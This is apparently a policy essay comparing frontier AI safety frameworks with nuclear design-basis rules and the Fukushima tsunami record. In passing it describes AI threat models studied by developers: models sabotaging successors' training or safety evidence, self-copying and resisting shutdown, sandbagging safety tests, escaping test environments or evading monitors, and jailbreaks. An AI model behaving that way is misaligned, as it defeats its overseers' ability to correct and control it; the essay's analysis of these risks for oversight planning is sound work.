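# How frontier AI capability thresholds should handle harms beyond the planned worst case

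## Design bases and AI safety frameworks

A design basis is the set of conditions and events that a facility's builders must show its protections can withstand. For a sea wall, engineers might choose a five-metre wave. Companies that develop the most capable AI models make a similar choice in their frontier safety frameworks, which are policies for assessing and limiting severe risks from those models. They plan their safeguards for a model with a certain level of ability and a certain kind of person trying to misuse it. But a wave can be higher than five metres, and a model can turn out more able than its developer planned for. What do the builder and the developer owe to everyone else in that case?

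One possible answer is to do nothing about the larger flood, because it is too unlikely to justify the expense. Another is to require the builder to work out in advance how the wall would fail, including whether water would trickle over the top or the whole wall would give way at once. The town could also keep pumps and evacuation routes ready in case the wall is too low. Some sites may be too dangerous to build on with any wall. Nuclear regulators have been choosing among answers like these for more than half a century, and the terms come from nuclear regulation.

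### What a reactor must withstand

In July 2026 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses reactors in the United States, proposed a large revision of its rules, *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*. The proposal repeats the existing legal definition of "design bases" as the functions that a part of the plant must perform and the values that designers choose as "reference bounds for design". For a flood barrier, the function might be to keep water out of a pump room, and the value would be a height of water.

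The NRC's glossary entry *Design-basis accident* defines the term as a postulated accident that a facility must withstand without losing the systems, structures and components that protect public health and safety. Another entry, *Design-basis phenomena*, covers earthquakes, floods and other natural events in nearly the same words. "Postulated" means that designers assume the accident happens, without predicting that it will. They then show by analysis that the plant would withstand it.

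In 1971 the Atomic Energy Commission, the NRC's predecessor, adopted the *General Design Criteria for Nuclear Power Plants*, which govern how severe a flood or other natural hazard designers must assume. Criterion 2 requires them to consider the most severe natural phenomena "historically reported for the site and surrounding area", and to add "sufficient margin" because the historical data are limited in accuracy, quantity and time span. They must also combine the effects of the natural event with those of normal operation and accidents, as appropriate, and account for the importance of the equipment's safety function. The wording was still the same in August 2026.

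Criterion 2 gives no number for the margin, though the risk without one can be large. Suppose a site has 100 years of flood records, the plant will run for 40 years, and no year is more flood-prone than any other. The largest flood of all 140 years is equally likely to fall in any one of them, so the chance that it falls within the plant's lifetime is 40/140, or about 29 per cent. That is also the chance that a wall built exactly to the historical record would meet a flood above it.

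More often, margin means the distance between the planned worst case and the point at which protection fails. If a flood wall designed for five metres of water holds until six, it has a metre of margin. A safeguard on an AI model can have margin in the same sense.

The design basis is more severe than anything operators expect to see. The 1971 criteria call the expected events "anticipated operational occurrences". These are conditions expected to occur at least once in the life of the plant, such as a turbine trip or the loss of all power from the grid. A reactor has to withstand them without damage to its fuel. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear Energy Activist Toolkit #17*, a guide by an American advocacy group, one test is that none of these events should raise the pressure in the reactor vessel more than 10 per cent above its design value. The same guide describes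 accidents as events that designers postulate but do not expect during the reactor's working life.

The design basis also stops short of the worst conceivable event. For accidents in which the reactor loses its cooling water, the largest case in the 1971 criteria is a complete break of the biggest pipe in the coolant system, with water escaping from both ends. That is a severe assumption, but the Atomic Energy Commission wrote in the same document that it had not finished working out requirements for systematic failures that disable several redundant parts together, though it told applicants to consider such failures in their designs. It was also still considering criteria against industrial sabotage. *Protection against external hazards*, a newer American reactor rule in the eCFR (the government's online edition of federal regulations), explicitly requires safety equipment to withstand natural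 and man-made hazards only "up to the design-basis external hazard levels".

### Past the design basis

A beyond-design-basis event is more severe than the design basis, or of a kind that the designers left out. The NRC's *Beyond design-basis accidents* describes accident sequences that are possible but were not fully considered by designers because they seemed too unlikely. The NRC adds that analysts study them anyway to learn what a design can withstand. The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), an industry research body, describes these events in *Beyond Design Basis* as "less frequent and/or more severe".

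A seven-metre wave hitting a five-metre wall is the simple case. It is harder to plan for a hazard that isn't on the list at all, such as a ship that breaks loose on a calm day and knocks a hole in the wall, which extra height would not prevent.

An exceedance is an event worse than the planned worst case. Exceedances are more common than the language of flood protection suggests. Legal Planet's *Going Beyond the "Design-Basis Event"* (2012), a post on an environmental-law blog a year after the Fukushima accident, describes the communities that grow up behind levees built for the "100-year storm". The phrase means a one per cent chance of flooding every year, or about 26 per cent over a 30-year mortgage (1 − 0.99³⁰), but residents take it to mean a century of safety.

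The tail of a distribution of possible harms contains the rare, most severe outcomes. A design basis excludes outcomes beyond some point in the tail. Planners usually justify that cutoff by how rarely events exceed it, which ignores how much harm those events would do. Suppose a once-in-100-years flood would do $10 million of damage to a town, while a once-in-1,000-years flood would overtop the levee and do $1 billion. The smaller flood would cost the town an average of $100,000 a year and the larger one $1 million. Planners who exclude the larger flood as too rare therefore leave out most of the expected harm.

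A design basis is still worth having, because a builder told to stop every imaginable wave would never finish the wall. A stated limit also gives inspectors something to check. Legal Planet's post objects that planning tends to end at the limit, and that the limit itself may be arbitrary.

American regulators have dealt with events beyond the design basis piecemeal. The NRC's main list of reactor definitions has never included "beyond design basis event", though the agency has written separate rules for particular cases such as a station blackout, in which a plant loses all alternating-current power. The July 2026 proposal would add a definition based on how often the initiating event occurs, according to the NRC's *Executive Order 14300* (2026), a set of slides for a public meeting that August. Design-basis events would keep the traditional conservative analysis, and beyond-design-basis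 events would get a more realistic one. The remaining events, which the agency counts as not credible, would get no regulatory treatment unless an existing rule already covers them, so doing nothing is a possible answer in nuclear safety too. The NRC would also let applicants depart from the General Design Criteria without seeking an exemption. In its slides, the agency estimated that it would publish the final rule in December 2026, but in Power Magazine's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*, its chairman, Ho Nieh, put the commissioners' review around the end of the year or early in 2027.

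### What a frontier safety framework contains

A frontier AI model is one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time. The same model may write software, explain a virology paper and operate a computer on its own. These abilities come from training on very large amounts of data. The developer does not build in each one separately, so it has to test the model to learn how strong each one is.

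METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, compares twelve frameworks in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). The frameworks usually start with a threat model, which is a plausible path from a model's abilities to a catastrophe. The most common threat models concern biological weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research. The developer uses the threat model to set a capability threshold, a stated level of ability that requires stronger safeguards. Developers then run tests called evaluations to check whether the model has reached that level.

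A safeguard is any measure that lowers the chance or size of harm. The developer can train the model to refuse certain requests, run classifiers (separate programs that screen the model's inputs and outputs), monitor how customers use the model, and guard its weights, the numbers that training produces. A thief who copies the weights can run the model without the developer's other protections. Decision rules then determine whether the developer may release the model or continue training it.

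In biology, for example, a developer might worry that someone with basic scientific training could use the model to turn a known pathogen into a weapon. The developer measures how much the model helps such people compared with the tools they already have. If the help is substantial, the developer keeps the model in-house until classifiers block that kind of assistance and the weights are secure.

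The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, calls this an "if-then" structure in its report *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025). The report identifies two thresholds within it. An "enabling capability threshold" marks an ability that could permit extreme harm if the developer released the model without further safeguards. An "acceptable training or deployment threshold" determines whether the model, with its safeguards in place, is safe enough to release or train further. The Forum supports this structure mostly because it lets developers delay spending on protection against abilities that do not exist yet, while giving them a trigger for acting once those abilities approach.

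That works only if the tests catch the ability in time. A model may do poorly on an evaluation because the testers gave it the wrong tools or too few attempts, and by METR's count only seven of the twelve policies commit to drawing out a model's full abilities during testing. METR also counts twelve that describe deployment safeguards and eleven that cover the security of the weights, but nine that have capability thresholds, nine that set conditions for halting deployment and eight that do so for halting development.

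In an AI safety framework, the planned worst case is a closer counterpart to a design basis than the capability threshold is. The planned worst case is the most demanding combination of model ability, attacker, scenario and setting that the developer intends its safeguards to handle. The threshold marks the point at which safeguards must be strengthened. Suppose a company tunes its classifiers to stop a novice who asks a hosted model about a known pathogen. A new model that crosses the novice threshold does not exceed the planned worst case, because the framework provides for that crossing. A team of experts seeking a new pathogen may well exceed it. So may a thief running a stolen copy of the model with the classifiers removed, unless the company has planned for that elsewhere in the framework.

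METR finds nine elements common to the policies, but none is a plan for events beyond the planned worst case. Halting conditions come close, but they apply when a developer notices that its safeguards have fallen behind. The commitment to update the policy over time also helps if the developer makes the update before the harm occurs.

### From the first policies to twelve

METR introduced the idea of AI safety frameworks in 2023, and the first policy followed that September. By the end of the year, Anthropic had its Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI had a beta version of its Preparedness Framework. At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to publish such policies, and four more joined them later. As of December 2025, METR counted twelve published policies, from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and NVIDIA. At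 least eight of the twenty committed companies therefore had no policy on METR's list. Six months earlier, the Frontier Model Forum had written of "more than a dozen" firms, but it named only its own members' frameworks.

The Forum lists nuclear energy, finance and national security among the fields whose practices shaped AI safety frameworks, because they all separate manageable risks from those that need exceptional precautions.

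Voluntary frameworks have since acquired some legal backing. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large frontier developers to write, publish and comply with a framework that includes thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk. Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, signatories must define tiers for each systemic risk, including at least one that the model has not yet reached. Developers must therefore consider risks beyond those of their current model, but a single additional tier may cover very little of the tail.

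Planning for harms beyond the expected worst case is urgent because, in 2026, AI models exceeded the assumptions behind their safeguards. Developers can now use those cases in their planning, and more capable models are coming.

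## Where AI safety frameworks set their worst case

A capability threshold marks the level of ability at which a developer must start or strengthen protection, while a design basis marks how far that protection reaches. For comparison, the operators of a storm-surge barrier might close its gates when forecasters expect the sea to rise three metres, although the closed gates can hold back five. The capability threshold corresponds to the three-metre trigger, and the design basis to the five-metre limit. Operators who knew only the trigger could close the gates on time in every storm and still not know how high a surge would flood the city.

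AI developers state their triggers prominently but don't state their limits in any one place, so a reader has to piece together the planned worst case from four parts: ability, attacker, scenario and setting (training, use inside the company or public release). Planning for severe cases in three of these parts does not make up for a gap in the fourth. For example, classifiers that would stop a team of experts from misusing the public product would not stop a model from attacking the company's own network during a test.

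Developers revise their safety frameworks often, so the dates matter. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) reached version 3.4 in July 2026, its fifth version that year. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is in its second version, from April 2025, but Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that a rewrite was under way in August 2026. OpenAI also wrote a *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet Californian and European legal requirements, but when it published that document in May, OpenAI (2026) described the Preparedness Framework as still the foundation of its approach. Google DeepMind published the third version of its Frontier Safety Framework in September 2025.

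### The ability assumed

Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model crosses the lower one when it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain known kinds of weapon and use them, with serious potential for catastrophic damage. It crosses the higher one when it can replace the experts whose scarcity is now the main barrier to developing new kinds of weapon. Anthropic describes a team with millions of dollars and some recent PhDs from leading universities that could use such a model to carry out the whole project, from designing the agent to spreading it. With only the best AI models of 2023, the same team would have had to recruit one of a few hundred world-leading specialists.

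That trigger precisely defines the weakest model that calls for the extra measures, but nothing in the table defines the strongest model those measures could still cope with. A model that could replace a single specialist belongs in the same row, with the same measures, as one that could outdo all of the few hundred specialists working together and design agents that none of them would have thought of.

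An AI system meets Anthropic's threshold for misalignment (goals or behaviour that its developers did not intend) if people rely on it heavily, it has extensive access to sensitive assets, and it has at least a "moderate" capacity for acting alone and for subterfuge. The danger is sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe irreversibly and substantially more likely. Anthropic expects this danger first inside AI companies, where a model could tamper with the training of its successors or with the evidence about their safety. The policy partly covers systems beyond this threshold. The case for safety may at first rest on what the model cannot do, but as that becomes harder to show, the developer will need monitoring, code review and evidence about what the model tends to do. Anthropic doesn't state how capable a saboteur those measures could contain. The last threshold in the table is automated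 AI research, which Anthropic declared met in November 2026, according to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026).

OpenAI sorts dangerous capabilities in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement into two tiers, High and Critical. High capabilities significantly increase the risk from existing routes to severe harm, while Critical capabilities open new routes with "no ready precedent". In biology, a High model gives a novice meaningful help, beyond the tools available in 2021, in creating a known threat. A Critical model enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or can do the full engineering or synthesis work through connected equipment without a person.

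Either of two abilities makes a model Critical in cybersecurity. The first is to find and build working zero-day exploits, from minor to severe, for many hardened (specially protected) critical systems, using tools but no human help. A zero-day exploit is an attack through a flaw that the software's makers do not yet know about. The second ability is to plan a new kind of attack on a hardened target and carry it out from start to finish when a person has supplied only a broad aim.

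OpenAI's instruction for every Critical entry was to halt further development until the company had specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. In April 2025 it had not specified them, and the safeguards in its appendix were examples for High models. The planned worst case therefore lay inside the High tier. Halting development is a strong response, but it works only if OpenAI notices the new ability before the model has done damage with it. The company wrote that it expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* named the first model to do so.

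Critical is the highest tier, so a model that finds exploits in many hardened systems would carry the same label as one that finds them in nearly every critical system on Earth within an afternoon. OpenAI kept this structure in its legal framework, whose top cyber tier repeats the Critical definition almost word for word. An open-ended top tier is a sensible trigger because no model can be too capable to fall within it. But it becomes a problem when a developer treats it as a description of what its safeguards must handle, because a safeguard that is adequate for the least capable models in the tier may be useless for more capable ones.

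Google DeepMind's triggers are "critical capability levels", at which a model without mitigations may pose a heightened risk of severe harm. Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons share one level, which a model reaches when it gives enough help to attackers with low to medium resources. Cyberattacks and harmful manipulation have one level each. AI research has two, one for substantially accelerating progress and one for fully automating the work of a research team. The company treats misalignment as an exploratory area and proposes automated monitoring of the model's reasoning while monitors can still follow it. For models that reason in ways monitors cannot follow, it writes that further mitigations may be necessary and that researchers are still developing them.

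### Plans, recommendations and strong arguments

Anthropic used to attach a list of controls to each level of AI capability. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the AI governance research centre GovAI, the original policy called these lists "AI Safety Levels" (ASLs), and Anthropic committed to pause if it could not put adequate measures in place before reaching the next level. The company rewrote the policy in February 2026. A table in the new version lists in one column what Anthropic plans to do whatever its competitors do, and in another what it thinks the whole industry would have to do to keep catastrophic risk low. Anthropic does not promise to meet those industry-wide recommendations alone.

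For new chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic's recommendations for the industry differ greatly from its own plans. It recommends that developers make even well-funded, well-staffed attackers unlikely to reliably jailbreak a model (get past its safeguards with cleverly built requests). It also recommends that stolen or modified weights not help such attackers cause catastrophic harm. Anthropic itself plans protections at least as strong as its existing ASL-3 measures, extended to more uses of the model and covering "the most likely vectors". It also plans to identify the worst threat pathways and share policy advice about them with governments. It does not say that it expects to meet its industry recommendation for new weapons. For known weapons, it writes that it expects to meet its recommendation continuously, though it cannot guarantee this against attackers who keep adapting.

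Anthropic has in effect published both the level of protection it plans to have and the level it thinks the danger requires. A well-funded and patient team trying to design a new pathogen may be beyond the first level but within the second. Most readers of safety frameworks never get this useful information from a developer. It also shows that a company can carry out all of its own plans while an attack it has described remains outside its planned worst case.

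The rewrite also changed what counts as adequate protection. In an appendix, Anthropic explains that it found lists of controls for future models "overly rigid" and prefers to specify the kind of argument a developer should make and the attackers it should address. A developer should now make a "strong argument" that, for example, its products or stolen weights will not make small teams significantly more likely to cause catastrophic harm.

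There is a good case for requiring an argument instead of a list of controls. A list that seems complete when a company writes it can miss next year's attack, and staff can tick every item without anyone asking whether the model is safe. An argument has to explain how the measures would work against an attacker. But a list lets an inspector check whether a control is in place and work out what it would fail to stop. An inspector asked whether safeguards are "strong" has no unit to measure them by. Anthropic concedes that developers may differ greatly in what they consider good risk assessment, and it suggests that third parties should judge the arguments. Under this approach, the limit depends on what the latest argument covers, so readers have to look for it in the Risk Reports that the company publishes every three to six months.

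OpenAI's legal framework comes closer to a written limit. When OpenAI accepts a model's remaining risk, it documents why, including "reasonably foreseeable conditions" under which the justification may no longer hold. Listing these conditions properly requires describing in advance how the limit could be exceeded. The list does not cover conditions that nobody foresaw, and the framework does not attach a particular response to each condition.

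### The attackers in scope

In nuclear security, a design-basis threat is the set of attackers, with stated numbers, skills and tools, that a facility's security must be able to defeat. The NRC's regulations for power reactors describe well-trained attackers who are willing to kill or die and who may attack from several directions at once. They can carry automatic weapons and explosives, arrive by land or water, set off a vehicle bomb, and have help from someone on the staff. The regulations also include an insider acting alone and a cyberattack. The NRC keeps the numbers out of the public text so that real attackers cannot plan around them, and guards at each plant periodically fight a mock assault by a team with the specified skills.

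The NRC limits the design-basis threat to what it thinks a private guard force can reasonably be expected to defeat. In 2007 it decided against adding an attack by a large aircraft. Since 1967, American regulations have also exempted reactor operators from protecting against attacks by "an enemy of the United States", whether a foreign government or another person. The question had come up when an opponent of the Turkey Point reactors in Florida argued that the plant should withstand an attack from Cuba. The Atomic Energy Commission answered that defending the country was the job of the armed forces, and that designing civilian reactors to survive military attack was impracticable. A federal appeals court upheld the rule in 1968.

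On 14 May 2025, eight days before it first released a model under its ASL-3 protections, Anthropic narrowed the ASL-3 security standard, which was meant to keep attackers from stealing model weights. The standard already excluded "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", who are employees working for a capable foreign government, willingly or under pressure. The revision excluded all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised insiders, according to the version history in Anthropic (2026).

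Anthropic gives its reasons in the policy's changelog. The biological threat that ASL-3 addresses involves large numbers of people with access to an unguarded model. Anthropic thought people were more likely to get that access through a universal jailbreak, a method that defeats the safeguards on almost any request, than through theft of the model's weights. Few employees could steal the weights, so the company judged that those who could did not significantly affect the risk. For its automated-research threshold, the danger was an AI system sabotaging the company from within, which generally does not require theft.

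This reasoning is a sound way to rank likely causes, but a weaker reason to leave one out altogether. A single thief who posted the weights online would also give many people an unguarded model, and the company could not undo the release, whereas it can patch a jailbreak. The argument also depends on the harm coming from many unskilled users, but Anthropic's higher biological threshold concerns one skilled, well-funded team, which needs only one copy of the model.

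The nuclear exclusion differs from Anthropic's. Reactor operators must defend against insiders but not against enemy states, while Anthropic excluded some of the most capable insiders, including any that a state had recruited. The Atomic Energy Commission said the armed forces would defend against the attackers it excluded. Anthropic argued that the attackers it excluded added little risk and named no one else to stop them, so its plan included no other defence if it was wrong about the risk.

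Version 3.4 does cover malicious employees in its industry recommendations for the automated AI research threshold, where Anthropic recommends controls on insiders with the highest levels of access, "up to and including the company's CEO". In the column for its own plans, Anthropic says it will keep central logs of all critical development work and have AI search them for signs of trouble, including suspicious behaviour by staff and AI systems. It does not set out a specific defence against sophisticated insiders in the rows on chemical and biological weapons.

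The attackers Google DeepMind plans for are easier to identify because it ties security to a public scale from RAND, an American research organisation. RAND defines five security levels by the attackers that each can probably stop. Level 2 covers professionals making opportunistic attempts, level 3 adds criminal syndicates and insiders, level 4 covers standard operations by the most capable state agencies, and level 5 covers those agencies' top-priority operations. Google DeepMind recommends level 2 for its weapons and cyber thresholds, level 3 for accelerated AI research and level 4 for automated AI research. On RAND's definitions, the level recommended for a model that has reached only the biological threshold does not cover theft by an insider. Anthropic's industry recommendations for new weapons and for automated research also roughly match level 4, one below the top.

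OpenAI writes that its security practices protect against "external and internal adversaries", but it does not say how skilled or well resourced the insiders might be. It lists many controls, from encryption to approval by several people for critical changes, without specifying an attacker that these controls must together defeat. When testing for misuse, its evaluators try to get everything from the system that the adversary in their threat model could. OpenAI treats each result as a lower bound because attackers may later find better techniques.

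A company can test its safeguards only against attackers it can recruit or imitate, whatever attacker it names. When Anthropic set its red-teaming goal in February 2026, it relied partly on a bug bounty, which pays outsiders for finding jailbreaks. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* acknowledge that it might have to stop attackers more sophisticated than these methods could simulate. The company therefore set out to build an in-house method at least as good as its hundreds of bounty hunters combined, and reported in October that an automated system had met the goal. This resembles the mock assaults at reactors, except that guards there know the size and equipment of the team they have to beat, while Anthropic's benchmark was the combined skill of whoever had signed up for the bounty.

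### The scenarios modelled

A risk must meet five criteria to become one of OpenAI's tracked categories. It must have a plausible causal path to severe harm, and OpenAI must be able to measure the ability involved. The harm must be severe. It must be "net new", meaning that nobody could produce the same outcome at that scale or cost with the tools of, say, 2021. It must also be immediate or impossible to remedy.

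Each criterion keeps the list manageable, but requiring that a risk be measurable can leave out extreme harms. OpenAI cannot set a numerical trigger for an ability that nobody knows how to test, so it puts such abilities on a second list of "research categories". In April 2025 that list included models that copy themselves and resist shutdown, models that deliberately underperform on safety tests, and models that undermine their own safeguards. It also included nuclear and radiological weapons, partly because researchers cannot fully study them without classified information. These are some of the most alarming possibilities in the document, and their protections are the least developed. OpenAI assigned a potential response to each category, but in several cases the response was to develop the threat model further or to tighten the safety case if the ability appeared.

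OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework and handles it through usage rules and investigations. Its legal framework, published a year later, includes harmful manipulation and loss of control because it follows the categories in the law, so the company now has two different lists of extreme scenarios. OpenAI calls its approach to manipulation and its tiers for loss of control outside self-improvement exploratory.

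Anthropic's framework has different gaps. Its table has no threshold for people using a model to carry out cyberattacks, though OpenAI and Google DeepMind both have one. The row on automated research mentions energy, robotics and weapons development as fields where very fast progress could upset the balance of power between countries, but Anthropic limits its evaluations for now to AI research, which it considers the easiest to assess and the most likely to come first. The company says the policy addresses only the catastrophic risks it prioritises most, and that it deals with other concerns elsewhere. A risk outside the table may therefore still get attention, but it has no threshold to trigger a response.

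A scenario can also combine items that a framework lists separately. OpenAI describes one such case, in which a model with strong cyber skills and the ability to act alone for long periods could break out of its test environment or evade monitoring, which would weaken OpenAI's ability to track every other risk. The company therefore requires safeguards against misalignment as well as misuse for large-scale internal use of a model with High cyber capability. This is good planning, but it depended on someone anticipating that particular combination.

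A company has to rely on its general ability to respond to combinations that nobody anticipated. In the 2025 revision, OpenAI made safety drills a lower priority and favoured continual red-teaming and assessment of its safeguards. Red-teaming of that kind finds weaknesses in the safeguards, while drills prepare people to respond when the safeguards fail. The later legal framework does include an incident response plan for AI, with steps for triage, investigation and reporting to authorities.

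Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) explicitly depends on a complete list of scenarios. Its argument about misalignment includes a separate claim that the company's threat modelling is sufficient. The report also lists limitations, including that models might have stronger covert abilities than Anthropic believes and that relevant abilities might change suddenly with scale. Either could mean that the company has planned for too little.

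### Training, internal use and release

Before customers can use a model, its developers spend some time testing and adapting it, and often use it to work on their own code. Many of the best-known safeguards do not operate at this stage. For instance, a classifier that screens customers' requests protects only the product it is attached to.

Evaluators may deliberately remove a model's safeguards during safety testing. To find out what the most dangerous users could do with a model, OpenAI takes a version that almost never refuses dangerous requests, gives it the best available tools, and tests it on dangerous tasks. There is no better way to measure the ability, but it means running a model with unusually few safeguards when its developers know least about it. Safety during the test therefore depends mostly on how well the test environment contains the model.

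OpenAI's requirements depend on a model's capability tier. A High model needs security controls during development and safeguards against misuse before external release. Only a Critical model needs safeguards that sufficiently minimise the risk during development. The framework covers significant internal agents as well as public releases, and OpenAI can choose to assess a checkpoint partway through training if its forecasts suggest a severe risk that early. A forecast that is too low can therefore delay both the test and the safeguards. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026) described new urgency in strengthening monitoring and containment across all stages of training.

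Anthropic covers internal use mainly through disclosure. Its Risk Reports include every publicly deployed model and any internal model that significantly exceeds earlier models in certain risks. At a minimum, they include any model the company uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research. If Anthropic determines between reports that an internal model poses significantly greater risks of misalignment or automated research than those it has already analysed in public, it must publish an analysis within 30 days of that determination. The policy contains little about containing a model during training, but the August Risk Report has sections on monitoring and on sandboxes, which are isolated computing environments, for both training and evaluation.

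Google DeepMind reviews a safety case, a structured argument that the risk is acceptable, before it releases a model that has reached a critical capability level. The 2025 version of its framework extended these reviews to large-scale internal deployment of models that reach the levels for AI research. Smaller internal uses do not trigger the same review, nor does internal use of a model that has reached a critical level only in biology.

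### Harm with a floor and no ceiling

The figures that developers and legislators give for harm are minimums. OpenAI counts harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. It says it set the threshold high so that the most severe risks get attention in proportion to their size. Google DeepMind refers to harm at "severe scale" without giving a figure.

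California's Senate Bill 53 sets a much lower floor. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute materially to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user. New York's legislature passed its RAISE Act in June 2025 with a floor of 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of damage. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after agreeing with legislators on amendments modelled on the Californian law.

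Anthropic uses "catastrophic risk" in what it calls its plain meaning, and gives existential threats and the fundamental destabilisation of global systems as examples. Its only concrete benchmark is in a footnote, where it describes new chemical and biological weapons as having the potential for consequences "comparable to or worse than those of COVID-19". The World Health Organization estimates that the pandemic caused about 14.9 million excess deaths in 2020 and 2021, so Anthropic's category begins at roughly 300,000 times the Californian floor.

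A floor is the right tool for deciding which risks belong in a framework, but it cannot determine how much protection is enough. Suppose a company's safeguards leave a one-in-a-million chance each year of an attack that kills 60 people, and the same chance of an attack that kills 60 million. Both are catastrophic under Californian law, but the smaller attack causes 0.00006 expected deaths a year and the larger one causes 60. A standard that treats the two alike is either far too strict for the smaller attack or far too lax for the larger one.

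Nobody could name the greatest harm that AI might do, and it would be strange to want a cap on harm. Standards of protection can instead rise with the possible harm, as when engineers require a higher sea wall where more people live behind it. AI safety frameworks do this in only a few steps, such as High and Critical, or RAND's security levels. Past the last step, a larger possible harm does not lead to a higher stated standard.

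| Framework | Part of the worst case | Plans for | Leaves out or leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Ability | Help with known and new chemical or biological weapons; sabotage by AI; automated AI research | How far past each threshold the measures still work |
| | Attacker | Small teams with basic skills; the most likely routes for better-funded teams | Sophisticated and state-compromised insiders, under the ASL-3 standard of May 2025 |
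| | Scenarios | Four thresholds, with research evaluations limited to AI | A threshold for misuse in cyberattacks; automated research in other fields |
| | Setting | Public release; internal models that pose significantly greater risks | Detailed rules for containment during training |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Ability | High models, with example safeguards | Safeguards for Critical models; any tier above Critical |
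| | Attacker | Novices in biology; professional hackers; insiders in general terms | The strongest attacker that security must defeat |
| | Scenarios | Biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, AI self-improvement | Full thresholds for self-replication, undermined safeguards and nuclear weapons; persuasion |
| | Setting | Release; large-scale internal use at High cyber capability; development at Critical | Misuse safeguards for High models before release |
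| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Ability | One level each for weapons, cyberattacks and manipulation; two for AI research | Higher levels for misuse; proven measures for models that monitors cannot follow |
| | Attacker | RAND security levels 2 to 4, depending on the threshold | Insiders at level 2; top-priority state operations at every level |
| | Scenarios | Misuse, AI research and, as an exploratory area, misalignment | A numerical definition of severe harm |
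| | Setting | Release; large-scale internal use of models that reach the AI research levels | The same review for other internal uses |

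## Reactors and levees that met more than they were designed for

Reactor operators and flood engineers have to state their design limits in numbers. After an accident, investigators can measure how far conditions exceeded those limits and find out which protections failed and who had expected it. They have done this in great detail for Fukushima Daiichi, a Japanese nuclear plant where three reactor cores melted in March 2011.

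### The design wave at Fukushima Daiichi

The Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO) built the plant's six reactors on the Pacific coast in the late 1960s and the 1970s. The International Atomic Energy Agency's technical study *The Fukushima Daiichi Accident* reports that the land there stood 30 to 35 metres above the sea, but TEPCO dug most of that height away. The main buildings of Units 1 to 4 stood on ground 10 metres above the sea, and those of Units 5 and 6 at 13 metres. Lower ground was closer to firm rock and made seawater for cooling cheaper to pump. Local records gave TEPCO no reason to expect the sea ever to rise that high.

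The designers assumed that the largest tsunami would be 3.1 metres high. A tsunami from Chile had reached that height in 1960 at Onahama, a port about 50 kilometres south of the plant. The designers had no tsunami records for the site and no evidence of large earthquakes directly offshore, and they treated this lack of data as support for the low figure.

Safety engineers in other countries already corrected for short records. They took the largest earthquake in a region's history, raised its magnitude, and assumed it struck at the closest possible point to the plant. The IAEA found that the earthquake assessment for Units 1 and 2 relied mainly on regional history without this extra margin. The earthquake behind the Chilean wave had a magnitude of 9.5, the largest ever recorded, and one of 9.2 hit Alaska in 1964. Both happened in the belt of earthquake zones around the Pacific, which also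 includes the Japan Trench off Fukushima. But Japanese seismologists did not agree that such an earthquake could happen near their coast, and TEPCO assumed a maximum of about magnitude 8 for the trench.

No Japanese rule obliged TEPCO to recalculate the wave while the plant was running, but it did so several times.

| Date | Tsunami height | Basis | What TEPCO did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1966 | 3.1 m | Chilean tsunami of 1960, as observed at Onahama | Put seafront equipment at 4 m and the main buildings at 10 m or 13 m |
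| 2002 | 5.4–5.7 m | Standard method of the Japan Society of Civil Engineers | Raised pumps, made buildings more watertight, wrote new procedures |
| 2009 | 6.1 m | Newer data on the seabed and tides | Raised the motors of pumps that remove heat after shutdown |
| 2007–2009 | About 15 m | Trial calculation with a magnitude 8.3 earthquake off Fukushima | Asked for a review of the method |
| 11 March 2011 | 14–15 m | The wave that came | |

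The 2002 figures come from a timeline in the trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International. The civil engineers' method specified which parts of the seabed could produce a tsunami, and none of them lay in the trench opposite Fukushima, so TEPCO could follow the method correctly without ever considering an earthquake there. *The official report of The Fukushima Nuclear Accident Independent Investigation Commission* (National Diet of Japan, 2012), written by a commission that Japan's parliament appointed, says that power companies were improperly involved in choosing the method. The regulator, the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA), then accepted it as a standard without examining whether it was valid.

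A government research body had proposed a different model in 2002, which did allow for an earthquake in that part of the trench. When TEPCO applied it between 2007 and 2009, the calculated wave reached a height of about 15 metres on land, enough to flood the main buildings. TEPCO asked the civil engineers to review their assumptions about where tsunamis could start, but took no extra precautions in the meantime. The engineers had not finished their review by March 2011.

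In Nuclear Engineering International's *TEPCO rebuts media reports about 2008 tsunami predictions*, a company spokesman called the calculation a voluntary trial that assumed severe conditions "without reasonable wave source models". TEPCO knew of no tsunami that had started off Fukushima, so it borrowed the source from an 1896 tsunami that began elsewhere. The defence has some merit, because the calculated wave height came close to the actual one partly by luck. The actual earthquake, at magnitude 9.0, released about eleven times as much energy as the magnitude 8.3 earthquake in the calculation. But TEPCO did not need a settled figure to examine what 15 metres of water would do to a plant that stood at 10 metres.

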